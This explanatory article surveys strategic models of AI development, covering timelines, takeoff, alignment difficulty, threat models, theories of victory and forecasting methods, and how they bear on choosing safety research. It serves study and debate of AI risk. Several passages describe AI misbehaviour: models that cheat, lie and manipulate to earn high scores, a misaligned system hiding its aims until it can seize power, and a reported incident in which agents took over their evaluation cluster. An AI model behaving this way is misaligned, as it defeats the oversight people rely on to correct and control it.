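# Strategic models of AI development and the choice of safety research directions

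## What a strategic model is and why it bears on the choice of research

In AI safety research, a strategic model is an explicit account of how AI development may go, what could go wrong, who acts, and which actions would change the outcome. Researchers and funders use these models to choose between research directions, which are lines of work that last months or years and are larger than one project but smaller than a field. Macrostrategy is the broader study of where effort should go to make the arrival of advanced AI go well. Many people in AI safety believe that choosing research problems well requires a strategic model, though others doubt that good research needs an overall plan.

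A researcher might have to choose between two projects. One is to build a tool that monitors today's AI agents for signs of sabotage, which companies could start using within a year. The other is to develop a mathematical theory of how AI systems come to have goals, which needs about ten years. Both projects are sound, and the researcher would be equally good at either. If AI systems far more capable than people arrive in four years, the theory will come too late. If they arrive in thirty, the tool will be obsolete by then, and the theory may be badly needed. Even the ten-year figure is uncertain, because AI systems might take over much of the theoretical work and finish it sooner. The researcher can't learn from either proposal when such systems will arrive or how much they will speed up the theory.

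The Global Priorities Project, a group in Oxford, described the same choice in an early plan for modelling the value of AI safety work. Direct work on safety is preferable if human-level AI comes soon, while theory and capacity building matter more if it is distant. The group added that the best work also depends on the design of the first human-level system and on whether something better would quickly replace it. In a separate piece, it noted that the value of work depends on when it is done. For example, work that has to proceed in sequence needs to start early, while work on a specific threat benefits from waiting until the threat is clear.

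The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, made such a choice in 2023. It had worked since about 2003 on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend, but it now put policy and public communication ahead of research. One reason was that by the end of 2020 its leaders had judged that the research programme they began in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI (2024) gave two other reasons in its *Mission and Strategy Update*: some of its staff found the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected, and policymakers and the public took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median estimate among its researchers was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work,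 was nine years away. By December 2024 MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments agreed to suspend frontier AI research.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with this conclusion in a dissent printed with the strategy update. She expected technical arguments aimed at regulators, government advisers and decision makers in AI companies to achieve more over the next one to three years than a push for regulation. Much of the disagreement was about who would listen and which arguments they would listen to. A reader objected on different grounds that conceptual advances such as special relativity often come suddenly, so slow progress on alignment so far is weak evidence about the next ten years.

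MIRI's case also illustrates most of the vocabulary. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as MIRI's nine-year median. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, described by its speed and by how many actors take part. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm would come about. A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a piece of work is supposed to improve the outcome. In MIRI's, public communication alarms policymakers, which leads to an international halt. The halt is an intermediate goal, which MIRI pursues because it should improve the final outcome.

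### The argument for having a model

The case for strategic models rests on four premises.

1. Research directions differ widely in value.
2. The value of a direction depends heavily on facts outside it, such as when advanced AI arrives and who builds it.
3. Feedback from the final outcome comes too late to correct the choice.
4. Anyone who picks a direction therefore relies on some model of those facts, stated or unstated.

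Proponents conclude that researchers should state their models and examine them.

A business learns from its profits whether its strategy works, but people who work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) have no equivalent feedback. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson make this point writing for Convergence, an organisation that studies strategy for reducing such risks. Even after a strategy project ends, it is hard to trace any consequence back to it.

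They also give the fullest argument that people always rely on some model when they choose what to do. In their scheme, values research is about what to care about, strategy research is about how best to achieve a high-level goal, and tactics research is about how to carry out the resulting plan. People who skip strategy act on unstated models instead, such as the rule that if something seems important, one should try to persuade influential people of it. A person can follow that rule for years without noticing it. Following it can also do damage, because a clumsy approach to the wrong policymakers may leave a government less willing to take the risk seriously.

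But the four premises show only that researchers use models, not that a stated model is better than a hunch. Rozendal and colleagues reply that unstated models in young fields are often wrong, because nobody has thought hard about them or exposed them to criticism, and that others can at least correct written ones. They concede that strategy research can go wrong too. Poor work can confuse the people it is meant to help, and work that exaggerates the uncertainty can hold back careful actors while careless ones take the lead.

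### How the idea developed

In a 2017 post, a member of staff at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute argued that AI strategy had stalled on questions too tangled and ill-defined for ordinary research methods. In the author's view, most policy work would have to wait until the few people with a talent for clarifying such questions had done so. The author no longer endorses the post, but the worry has persisted.

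Rozendal and colleagues gave a general account of when strategy research is worthwhile. They propose that progress at any level of research follows an S-curve. It is slow while the concepts are vague, speeds up as each answer raises new questions, and slows again once people have either answered the big questions or found them intractable. Extra effort then does more good one level down. Their rule is to work at the highest level that is still sensitive to new information, and they judged that for existential risk this level was strategy.

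They accepted that the case weakens if dangerous AI is close, since a strategy takes time to turn into action and people may do better to act on their best current guess. They were reluctant to assume short timelines, partly because hurried action often does lasting harm. A commenter named Max thought this style of research had already found nearly all the major considerations it could reliably find, and he invited the Convergence team to prove him wrong within a few years.

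*A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2021) gave that doubt some support. Muehlhauser headed AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder whose work in this area was motivated by longtermism, a concern for effects on the far future. The funder could not find enough good ways to spend its money. Few people shared its aims, so it mostly had to support people with other motives, and for that it needed to know which intermediate goals were worth funding. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced colleagues, Muehlhauser found very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm, or even on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk. Research that might settle such questions was hard to define and hard to delegate to anyone who did not already think about them in the same way.

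Muehlhauser lacked strategic clarity, but he did not tell everyone to look for it. Several people, himself included, had tried for years without clearly improving matters. He advised most people to build skills and credibility for an "AI crunch time", a period of decisive choices. He guessed that this period, if it came this century, would begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years. His advice also depends on timelines, since it is much less useful to someone who expects the decisive choices next year than to someone who has a decade to build a reputation.

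The think tank Rethink Priorities tried to provide some of the missing clarity with its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. It wrote to 229 people with relevant knowledge, and 107 replied. It asked them how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals. It also asked for their theory of victory, a high-level account of how the arrival of advanced AI could go well overall. The responses came in October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and a member of the team later warned that readers might notice some odd omissions.

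*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, an essay from 2022 or later, distinguishes parameter estimates, which forecast single quantities such as timelines, takeoff speed or the difficulty of alignment, from holistic macrostrategy, which combines them into one model that can guide action. A forecast that AGI is eight years away isn't enough to decide what to work on, but combined with an estimate that a certain research agenda needs fifteen years, it counts against that agenda. Similarly, the kind of system that first reaches AGI affects takeoff speed, which affects whether research on overseeing AI systems can succeed. The author guessed that hundreds of people worked on alignment but fewer than twenty worked mainly on combined models.

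A dispute in the comments shows how much can depend on one parameter, the speed of takeoff. The essay's author expected alignment to depend heavily on "last mile" work by the first developer of AGI, in roughly the two years before it arrives. A commenter objected that this seemed to assume a single AGI and a very fast takeoff. The author first replied that going from unremarkable systems to AI that controls the world would take a year or two, then withdrew that estimate and gave a median of about three and a half years, with a range from six months to fifteen years. If takeoff is slow and several companies reach AGI at different times, the last mile is harder to identify and there may be more than one.

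The essay's forecasts about actors are now dated. Its author expected one of five developers (DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Brain or Meta's laboratory FAIR) to build AGI, but Google merged two of them in 2023. The author also thought China was increasingly unlikely to win the race. American companies still lead, but Chinese developers are only some months behind and now make the best openly available models. The essay also suggested that language models are better understood as simulators than as agents, which made using them for alignment research seem safer. That view fits poorly with models that now carry out long tasks on their own. These errors do not affect the distinction between estimating parameters and combining them, but they show how quickly a combined model can go out of date.

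### How widely does the value of research vary?

The same essay relies on a strong version of the first premise. Its author expects the best AI interventions to be more than a hundred times more effective in expectation than the median one, but offers no measurement. Such a distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few options account for much of the total value.

The best evidence comes from other fields. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) gathers data on the cost-effectiveness of programmes in health, education, social policy and climate. The top 2.5% of programmes were roughly 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the median, and 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. The gap with the median exceeded a hundredfold in only two of the seven main data sets, those on public health in the UK and education in poorer countries.

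Those figures measure past results, but a researcher has to choose in advance. Lottery tickets all have the same value before the draw, even though one turns out to be worth a fortune. Measurement error also exaggerates the differences between programmes, because the ones that look best have usually had some luck. In an early data set, insecticide-treated bednets saved 90 years of healthy life per $1,000, but a later estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell works out at about 6. After allowing for such effects, 80,000 Hours guesses that the top measurable programmes in an area are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean. Including work that can't be measured in advance, such as basic research and advocacy, might widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10.

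The size of the gap depends on whether programmes are compared with the mean or the median. Someone who picks at random can expect the mean, which in the original health data was about four times the median. If that ratio held in general, the best measurable programmes would be about 12 to 40 times as good as the median. A hundredfold gap is then possible only by including the factor for unmeasurable work, which is the least certain number in the calculation, and none of the data concern AI research.

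The closest thing to a direct comparison is a ranking by experts. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate areas of technical AI safety and security research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability, then multiplied the two averages. Among the 76 areas with enough ratings, the top score was 21.25, the median about 13.9 and the lowest 4.67. The top score is only about one and a half times the median, but this isn't evidence against a heavy tail, because respondents rated how far they agreed that solving a problem would significantly reduce severe harm, and people can agree strongly about problems that differ a hundredfold in value. The sample was also small. Of the 515 people invited, 53 took part, and only three or four of them rated the top area.

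The survey is more informative about the choice between the tool and the theory. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents came fourth, with 19.7. Embedded agency, the theoretical study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, came 59th, with 10.96. But the question on tractability asked what an extra $10 million could achieve within two years, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge puts long-term work at a disadvantage. A theory that takes ten years to develop could hardly do well on such a question, whatever its merits. The two-year window works like an assumption about timelines, and it builds an advantage for the tool into the question.

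The argument for strategic models can hold even if research directions differ in value by much less than a hundredfold. A threefold difference is worth some effort to find, provided that a model can identify the better direction in advance. The argument is stronger if some work does harm. In a database of about 370 American social policies that 80,000 Hours examined, 19% left people worse off overall. If the same is true of some AI safety work, a model that only identified directions to avoid would be useful even without a heavy tail, but Muehlhauser's colleagues could not agree on which directions those were.

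## What a strategic model contains

A full strategic model covers eight subjects: timelines, takeoff, the difficulty of alignment, threat models, the actors who will build and deploy advanced AI, political will and lead time, the routes by which research reaches those actors, and a theory of victory. Disagreement about any one of them can lead two researchers to choose different research directions.

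### Timelines

Forecasters use several milestones for their timelines. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenarios *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, uses two main ones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a more capable AI, good enough that the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Other people forecast superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, or full automation, meaning roughly that AI can do all the work people do.

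The group's timelines shortened considerably in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

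The November change followed a report from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying internal data and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Anthropic's employees had put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls and one person's speed-up doesn't translate into an equal speed-up for the whole company. Even a twofold speed-up surprised many specialists. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential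 RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The benchmark index behind the estimate may also overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on actual work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than forecasts generally imply, and that the gap is growing.

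Informed people's AI timelines still differ by more than a decade. On 27 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagreed about the chance that an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, sooner than the three decades to AGI in the title of Erdil's April 2025 interview with Patel. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and explains why in *Responding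 to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

These differences matter more for some projects than for others. A two-year project that must finish before an explosion has about an 80% chance of being in time on Erdil's figures and less than 50% on Kokotajlo's, so its expected value changes by a factor of about two. The gap is probably much wider for the ten-year theory of AI systems' goals. People would have a better than even chance of finishing the theory before full automation on Erdil's median, but on Kokotajlo's view it would probably be ready in time only if AI systems did most of the work.

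### Takeoff and the number of leading developers

Erdil traced most of the disagreement with Kokotajlo to one hypothesis about the speed of takeoff, the software-only singularity. On this hypothesis, even if a company's computing power is fixed and its data roughly fixed, better AI systems can use these resources more efficiently to build still better ones, and the cycle continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it slows down. The result might be ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to assign this a high probability. Kokotajlo expects that once AI automates the whole research process, progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot, and current weaknesses such as inefficient learning from data will soon disappear.

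METR's findings only partly support Kokotajlo. Ten years of progress in six months would be a twentyfold speed-up, and METR estimated a speed-up of about twofold. Infobae reports that METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but that it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

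A fast takeoff also tends to reduce the number of leaders. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that rapid progress turns a small lead in calendar time into a large advantage in capability. If takeoff is slow, several developers are more likely to have comparable systems at once.

Research on how to check safety work done by AI is more valuable if takeoff is fast. Christiano hopes that AI systems will find a way to align superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. People would have months or less to judge whether a proposed solution was sound, and they would need methods they had already tested. If takeoff lasts ten years, human researchers can do more of the safety work themselves.

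### The difficulty of alignment

The difficulty of alignment is the extra effort needed to build a system that actually pursues the intended aims, compared with one that only appears to. The comparison matters because a developer may deploy a system that looks good enough. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that building a system that avoids dangerous power-seeking would be much harder than building one that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy.

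Christiano is among the more worried specialists in 2026. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), current training produces models that try to get high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to do so, and penalties sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. If companies built AI as fast as they could, Christiano would put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50%. Others find it more reassuring that today's systems mostly behave well. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much this good behavior tells us about far more powerful systems.

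Christiano's organisation works on a theoretical backup plan for alignment in case today's methods fail completely. Better grading of models' work and fixes for reward hacks (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly) should help for the next few generations of models, but Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. The backup plan will have little use if ordinary methods turn out to be enough, but it could be one of the few lines of work that still matter if they fail.

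### Threat models

A good causal model of a threat shows where somebody could intervene and what stopping the threat would require, as Stein-Perlman (2023) explains in *Framing AI strategy*. Five threats are especially prominent:

- In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with unintended goals gain power and prevent people from taking it back.
- In misuse, people direct AI towards serious harm, for example by using it to design weapons or attack infrastructure.
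- In a concentration of power, a small group uses obedient AI systems to dominate everyone else, because it no longer needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials or workers.
- War could follow if one state feared that a rival's AI would soon give it a decisive advantage.
- In a gradual loss of human influence, people hand over one decision after another because AI makes each of them better or more cheaply, until they can no longer change course.

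The evidence for misaligned takeover became more concrete in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster running their evaluation, an incident known as the Hugging Face hack. Christiano and Wiblin argue that this closely resembled a takeover attempt, differing mainly in that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano puts the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than 1%. Patel introduced Erdil as someone who does not expect AI to kill everyone within the next few years.

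Alignment research is most valuable to someone who fears misaligned takeover. It does much less to prevent a concentration of power, since an AI that reliably does what its operator wants will also help an operator who wants to overthrow a government. Someone who thinks a concentration of power is more likely than misaligned takeover has reason to study who can give AI systems orders and which orders the systems should refuse.

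### Who will build and deploy the systems

The main actors in Stein-Perlman's account are AI companies, states (above all the United States), standards bodies and suppliers of computing power. Stein-Perlman also lists actions open to states and companies. States can regulate or nationalise companies, fund large projects, sign treaties and disrupt projects abroad. Companies can delay a release, open themselves to auditors, and coordinate or merge with rivals. People make such lists to find actions that an actor would willingly take but would not think of without help.

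A few companies lead in 2026, but specialists disagree about how long control will stay with them. Christiano warns that the companies' security is too weak to keep a determined state out, so China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. A model with three careful developers would then have to add a fourth, less predictable developer. Carlsmith expects the least cautious developers to use risky systems first and pressure the rest to follow.

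The value of tools for monitoring AI agents depends heavily on the strategic model's assumptions about who can run powerful systems. If every powerful system runs only on its developer's computers, a handful of companies can protect everyone by adopting a good monitor. Once other people have copies, they can run them without a monitor, and research on defending the outside world becomes more valuable.

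### Political will and lead time

Carlsmith uses the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up, in resources or capability, by choosing the safer method. For Stein-Perlman, success requires this tax to be smaller than what developers would accept. Suppose the safe version of a system takes six months longer to build, and the leading company has a three-month lead and will not risk letting a rival catch up. The company will build the unsafe version. Technical research that cut the delay to two months would solve the problem, and so would an agreement that added four months to the company's lead.

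Signs of political will in late 2026 are mixed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, but Anthropic's own progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. The biggest companies promised at the White House to do so, and China rejected Amodei's call, according to news reports collected by Shapira in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

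Specialists who share many of the same fears also disagree about when to use the available political will. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Erdil and Kokotajlo think that if a good outcome needs a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China.

Safety methods that require few resources become more valuable when political will is low, because companies may adopt them without being forced to. Security research protects a company's lead, which gives it time to work on safety. A company that is nine months ahead loses that time if a rival can copy its model.

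### How research reaches those who act

A research result affects the outcome only when someone who can change an AI system, a company's policy or a law acts on it. It might reach them through a company's safety team, an outside evaluator, a regulator or public opinion.

METR's work at Anthropic illustrates one route. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that they would automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied publicly that many of METR's conclusions about the speed of progress matched his own, and promised that the company would publish its own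 analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy. Within days, the AI Futures Project had also revised its forecasts.

This approach worked because Anthropic gave METR access, and Anthropic also decided what METR could publish. The value of research on measuring AI progress therefore depends on how much access researchers have to the companies. Without internal data, METR would have missed the unreleased models that raised its estimate of the acceleration.

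People agree less about how to approach governments. In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, Maas (2022) observes that those who want policies written specifically for future AI recommend talking openly to policymakers about AGI, while some who prefer to set precedents through rules for today's AI would rather avoid the subject.

### Theories of victory

People in AI governance hold many different theories of victory. Maas's catalogue describes fourteen perspectives and leaves a fifteenth place open for one Maas had not thought of.

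| Perspective | Plan |
|---|---|
| Exploratory | Do more research first, because acting now is too uncertain |
| Pivotal Engineering | Align the first AGI in a single attempt, then use it to remove the danger from unsafe systems |
| Prosaic Engineering | Improve alignment tools on existing systems and spread them |
| Partisan | Help one trusted developer to get there first |
| Coalitional | Build advanced AI in a joint programme, to avoid a race |
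| Anticipatory | Pass policies now that are designed for future AI |
| Path-setting | Regulate today's AI in ways that set good precedents |
| Adaptation-enabling | Keep new institutions flexible enough to govern later systems |
| Network-building | Build an influential community that can advise at the decisive time |
| Environment-shaping | Improve institutions, norms and cooperation in general |
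| Containing | Delay advanced AI or prevent it |
| System-changing | Change society fundamentally before expecting a good outcome |
| Skeptical | Wait, because the danger is unreal or nobody can influence it |
| Prioritarian | Work on other existential risks instead |

One commenter identified with ten of these perspectives and thought people should pursue nearly all of them. Maas agreed that they can be combined but pointed out that some conflict. Helping one developer to win, for instance, makes it harder to bring its rivals into a joint programme. Research on how states could verify that others have stopped training powerful models matters a great deal from the Containing perspective and much less from the Partisan one.

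A theory of victory also has to cover what happens after alignment succeeds. In November 2026 critics accused Anthropic of planning to hand power over to AI, and Amodei replied at length. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz says he thinks the company has no plan at all on this point. Many people in the debate said they opposed such a handover. But according to *AI #197*, many also came to think that the pressure for one would be very strong, and that once superintelligence exists, every known alternative looks worse in some way.

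### How the components interact

Maas's own tentative position depends on the chances of alignment as well as on timelines. By default, Maas favours a mixture of six perspectives that provide information or keep options open. If timelines are extremely short and the chances of alignment are reasonably good, Maas would switch to Anticipatory policy and Pivotal Engineering. If alignment is very unlikely to succeed, Maas would choose Containing.

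Short timelines rule out slow agendas, at least in the scenarios where those timelines come true. But researchers need not put all their effort into the scenario they consider most likely. Stein-Perlman suggests weighting each world by its probability multiplied by how much the work would improve it. Suppose someone gives an early intelligence explosion a 20% chance, as Erdil does, and their work would raise the chance of a good outcome by 2 percentage points in that world and by 0.3 points in slower ones. The early scenario then contributes 0.4 points and the slower ones 0.24, so work on the early scenario is the better choice even though that scenario probably won't happen.

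Stein-Perlman suggests that work on short timelines might have more effect because the near future is easier to foresee, fewer people will have had time to help, and researchers can revise their plans later if AI turns out to be further off. The calculation is crude, since most research is of some use in several possible futures, and a community gains by covering more than one. Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

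Takeoff speed determines whether problems appear early enough for researchers to study them. In a slow takeoff, Carlsmith expects failures of increasing severity, such as AI systems that steal money or seize infrastructure. People would contain many of them, then recall products, pass laws and change their safety standards. Researchers could study each failure before more capable systems arrived. A rapid takeoff leaves less time for this, so work that predicts failures becomes more valuable.

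A slow takeoff doesn't guarantee useful warnings. A misaligned system with long-term aims might behave well for years after deployment, because seizing power too early would risk detection. Research on hidden misalignment therefore keeps much of its value even in a slow takeoff.

### Carlsmith's argument as a small strategic model

Carlsmith's report, written at Open Philanthropy, examines one threat model, misaligned power-seeking. Its argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith gives each of the argument's six premises a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true. He does not discuss which interventions would help, but it is fairly clear which research would affect each premise.

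| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Research that acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Forecasting estimates it; only research on how to delay AI could lower it |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised or less agent-like systems that do the same jobs |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Alignment methods, and tests that expose bad systems before release |
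| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Monitoring, incident analysis and rules on deployment |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Cyber defence, shutdown methods and international coordination |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Philosophy of value and of AI's moral status |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising the 65% for feasibility to 100% would give only about 8%, so most of a large increase would have to come from higher probabilities for later premises or from scenarios outside the argument.

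When factors are multiplied, cutting any one of them by a quarter cuts the product by a quarter. The best research target is therefore the premise whose probability a given effort can reduce by the largest proportion, which may not be the most probable or most alarming premise. But reducing one factor can increase another. For example, better testing would stop many misaligned systems before release, but the ones that got through might be the best at deception, and so more likely to cause a disaster.

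Multiplying conditional estimates has serious weaknesses. The arithmetic is valid if each estimate assumes the earlier premises, but people find it hard to imagine how much their views would change if those premises came true. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps can lower the total without any new evidence. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems. Catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, so the product is a lower bound.

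Small errors also compound. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten points gives about 12%, and lowering them by ten points gives about 2%. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to 40%. A shorter version with three premises also came to about 5%, but this is weak confirmation because Carlsmith had tried to keep the two sets of numbers consistent. Very short arguments, on the other hand, can hide how many things must go wrong. The six-premise version is most useful for locating disagreements. Two people with the same total may disagree about which premise research could change, and that matters more than the total when choosing a project.

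### Agents or an economy

Carlsmith's premises leave open whether advanced AI will act as a single agent or resemble an economy, in which many systems trade, compete and specialise and none is in charge. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group concerned with preventing extreme suffering, sets out the difference in *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*.

If one agent-like system might become far more capable than people, the central problem is making it act on human values. Technical research can then make a large difference, especially if takeoff is too fast for people to correct mistakes. In an economy-like future, there is no unified agent to align. As with industrialisation, change is gradual and hard to steer by technical means. Customers and regulators also give companies commercial reasons to fix many ordinary failures, so an outside safety researcher adds less. Work on AI policy,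 cooperation between countries and who benefits from AI becomes more useful, as does technical work on problems that companies would neglect.

CLR adds that the first kind of advanced AI matters most. Even if a single powerful agent eventually emerges from an AI economy, that economy's systems will shape it most, and today's technical work will have little direct influence on it. The essay leans towards long timelines, slow takeoff and economy-like AI, so it expresses mild scepticism that technical work on control is the best option.

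Recent evidence counts more clearly against the long timelines than against an economy of AI agents. Christiano expects that there could soon be billions of AI agents, and a conversation between Erdil and Matthew Barnett published by Epoch AI also contrasts decentralised agents and economic forces with the idea of a "single AGI". But billions of agents would not necessarily form an economy. CLR notes that a system spread over many places can still act as one agent, and copies of the same model might pursue the same aims. A researcher who is unsure which future to expect could study when copies of a model cooperate without being told to. If they often do, alignment research on the underlying model becomes more valuable. If they mostly act independently, rules for how they trade and compete matter more.

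## How strategic models are built and tested

Researchers build strategic models in three main ways. In a worldview investigation, they answer one large question at length. In nearcasting, they imagine the decisive events happening in a world much like today's. In scenario writing, they describe the future as a dated sequence of events. Scenarios are the easiest of the three to check because they include particular events at particular times.

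### Worldview investigations

Worldview investigation is Open Philanthropy's term for a long report on a single question whose answer would change what people should do, such as when AGI will arrive or how hard alignment will be. The investigator starts with whatever evidence exists, which is usually thin, then typically splits the question into parts that are easier to estimate, puts a number on each and combines the numbers. Experienced people criticise early drafts, and in the final report the author explains how confident they are in each claim so that readers can substitute their own numbers. The result is a range of dates or a probability, such as Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe from power-seeking AI.

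Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" forecast when AI would have at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, then when developers would have the equivalent of that much, allowing for better algorithms. The median estimate was 2050. Tom Davidson later added the effect of AI on AI research and got 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. With newer data, Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The original dates now look too late, but because Davidson wrote down the inputs, other people could replace the wrong ones and keep the rest.

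Muehlhauser thought that a single paper shorter than about 100 pages rarely improves strategic understanding, and that the most useful work takes one to five years of full-time effort. A reader objected that a series of short papers lets other people criticise each piece before anyone builds on it. Muehlhauser agreed that this can work for one author or team, but thought different authors almost never manage to build on each other's short papers. Few critics, however, will read work as long as Open Philanthropy's reports on timelines, which total about 355,000 words.

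### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed nearcasting in 2022. A nearcaster assumes that transformative AI will arrive soon, in a world with today's companies, governments and training methods. They work out what would go wrong and how best to respond, then ask which conclusions would still hold if transformative AI came later or through other methods.

Karnofsky's example is a fictional company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think that within a year they can build AI that automates scientific research. Magma trains its models mainly through human feedback on many kinds of task and understands little of what happens inside them. It can delay a system by 6 to 24 months for safety without a less careful rival overtaking it. These assumptions narrow the vague question of how to prepare for advanced AI to what Magma should do with those months.

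Forecasters can share the same assumptions and still reach different answers. Two forecasters who extended the exercise put Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe at 25% and 56%. One thought that doubling the effort to reduce the risk would change it by about 3% in relative terms, and the other thought 0.4%.

Like Stein-Perlman, Karnofsky thought worlds where AI arrives soon deserved special attention. He also thought that repeating a nearcast as the world changes would provide some feedback, though not good feedback. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later, and noted that assuming AI arrives suddenly in an otherwise familiar world implies a faster takeoff than he expected. One commenter complained that the name makes nearcasts seem more credible by associating them with election and weather nowcasts, which have a track record.

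The central assumption of nearcasting has become less artificial by late 2026. A nearcast is almost the same as a forecast for someone who expects superhuman AI researchers next year, but someone who shares Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation still has to work out how the world will have changed by then.

### Scenario writing

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) based *AI 2027* on trends, wargames, expert comments and experience at OpenAI. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. In the resulting chronicle, which includes dates and numbers, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its coding, then its AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. After finishing an ending in which the race continues, they used roughly the same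 premises to write a more hopeful one in which development slows.

*AI 2027* is a forecast, and its authors said explicitly that they were not recommending anything. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland placed the scenario at about the 80th percentile for speed, which implies roughly a one in five chance of progress at least that fast. In a 2026 AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific hypotheses can be worth working through even when they are unlikely.

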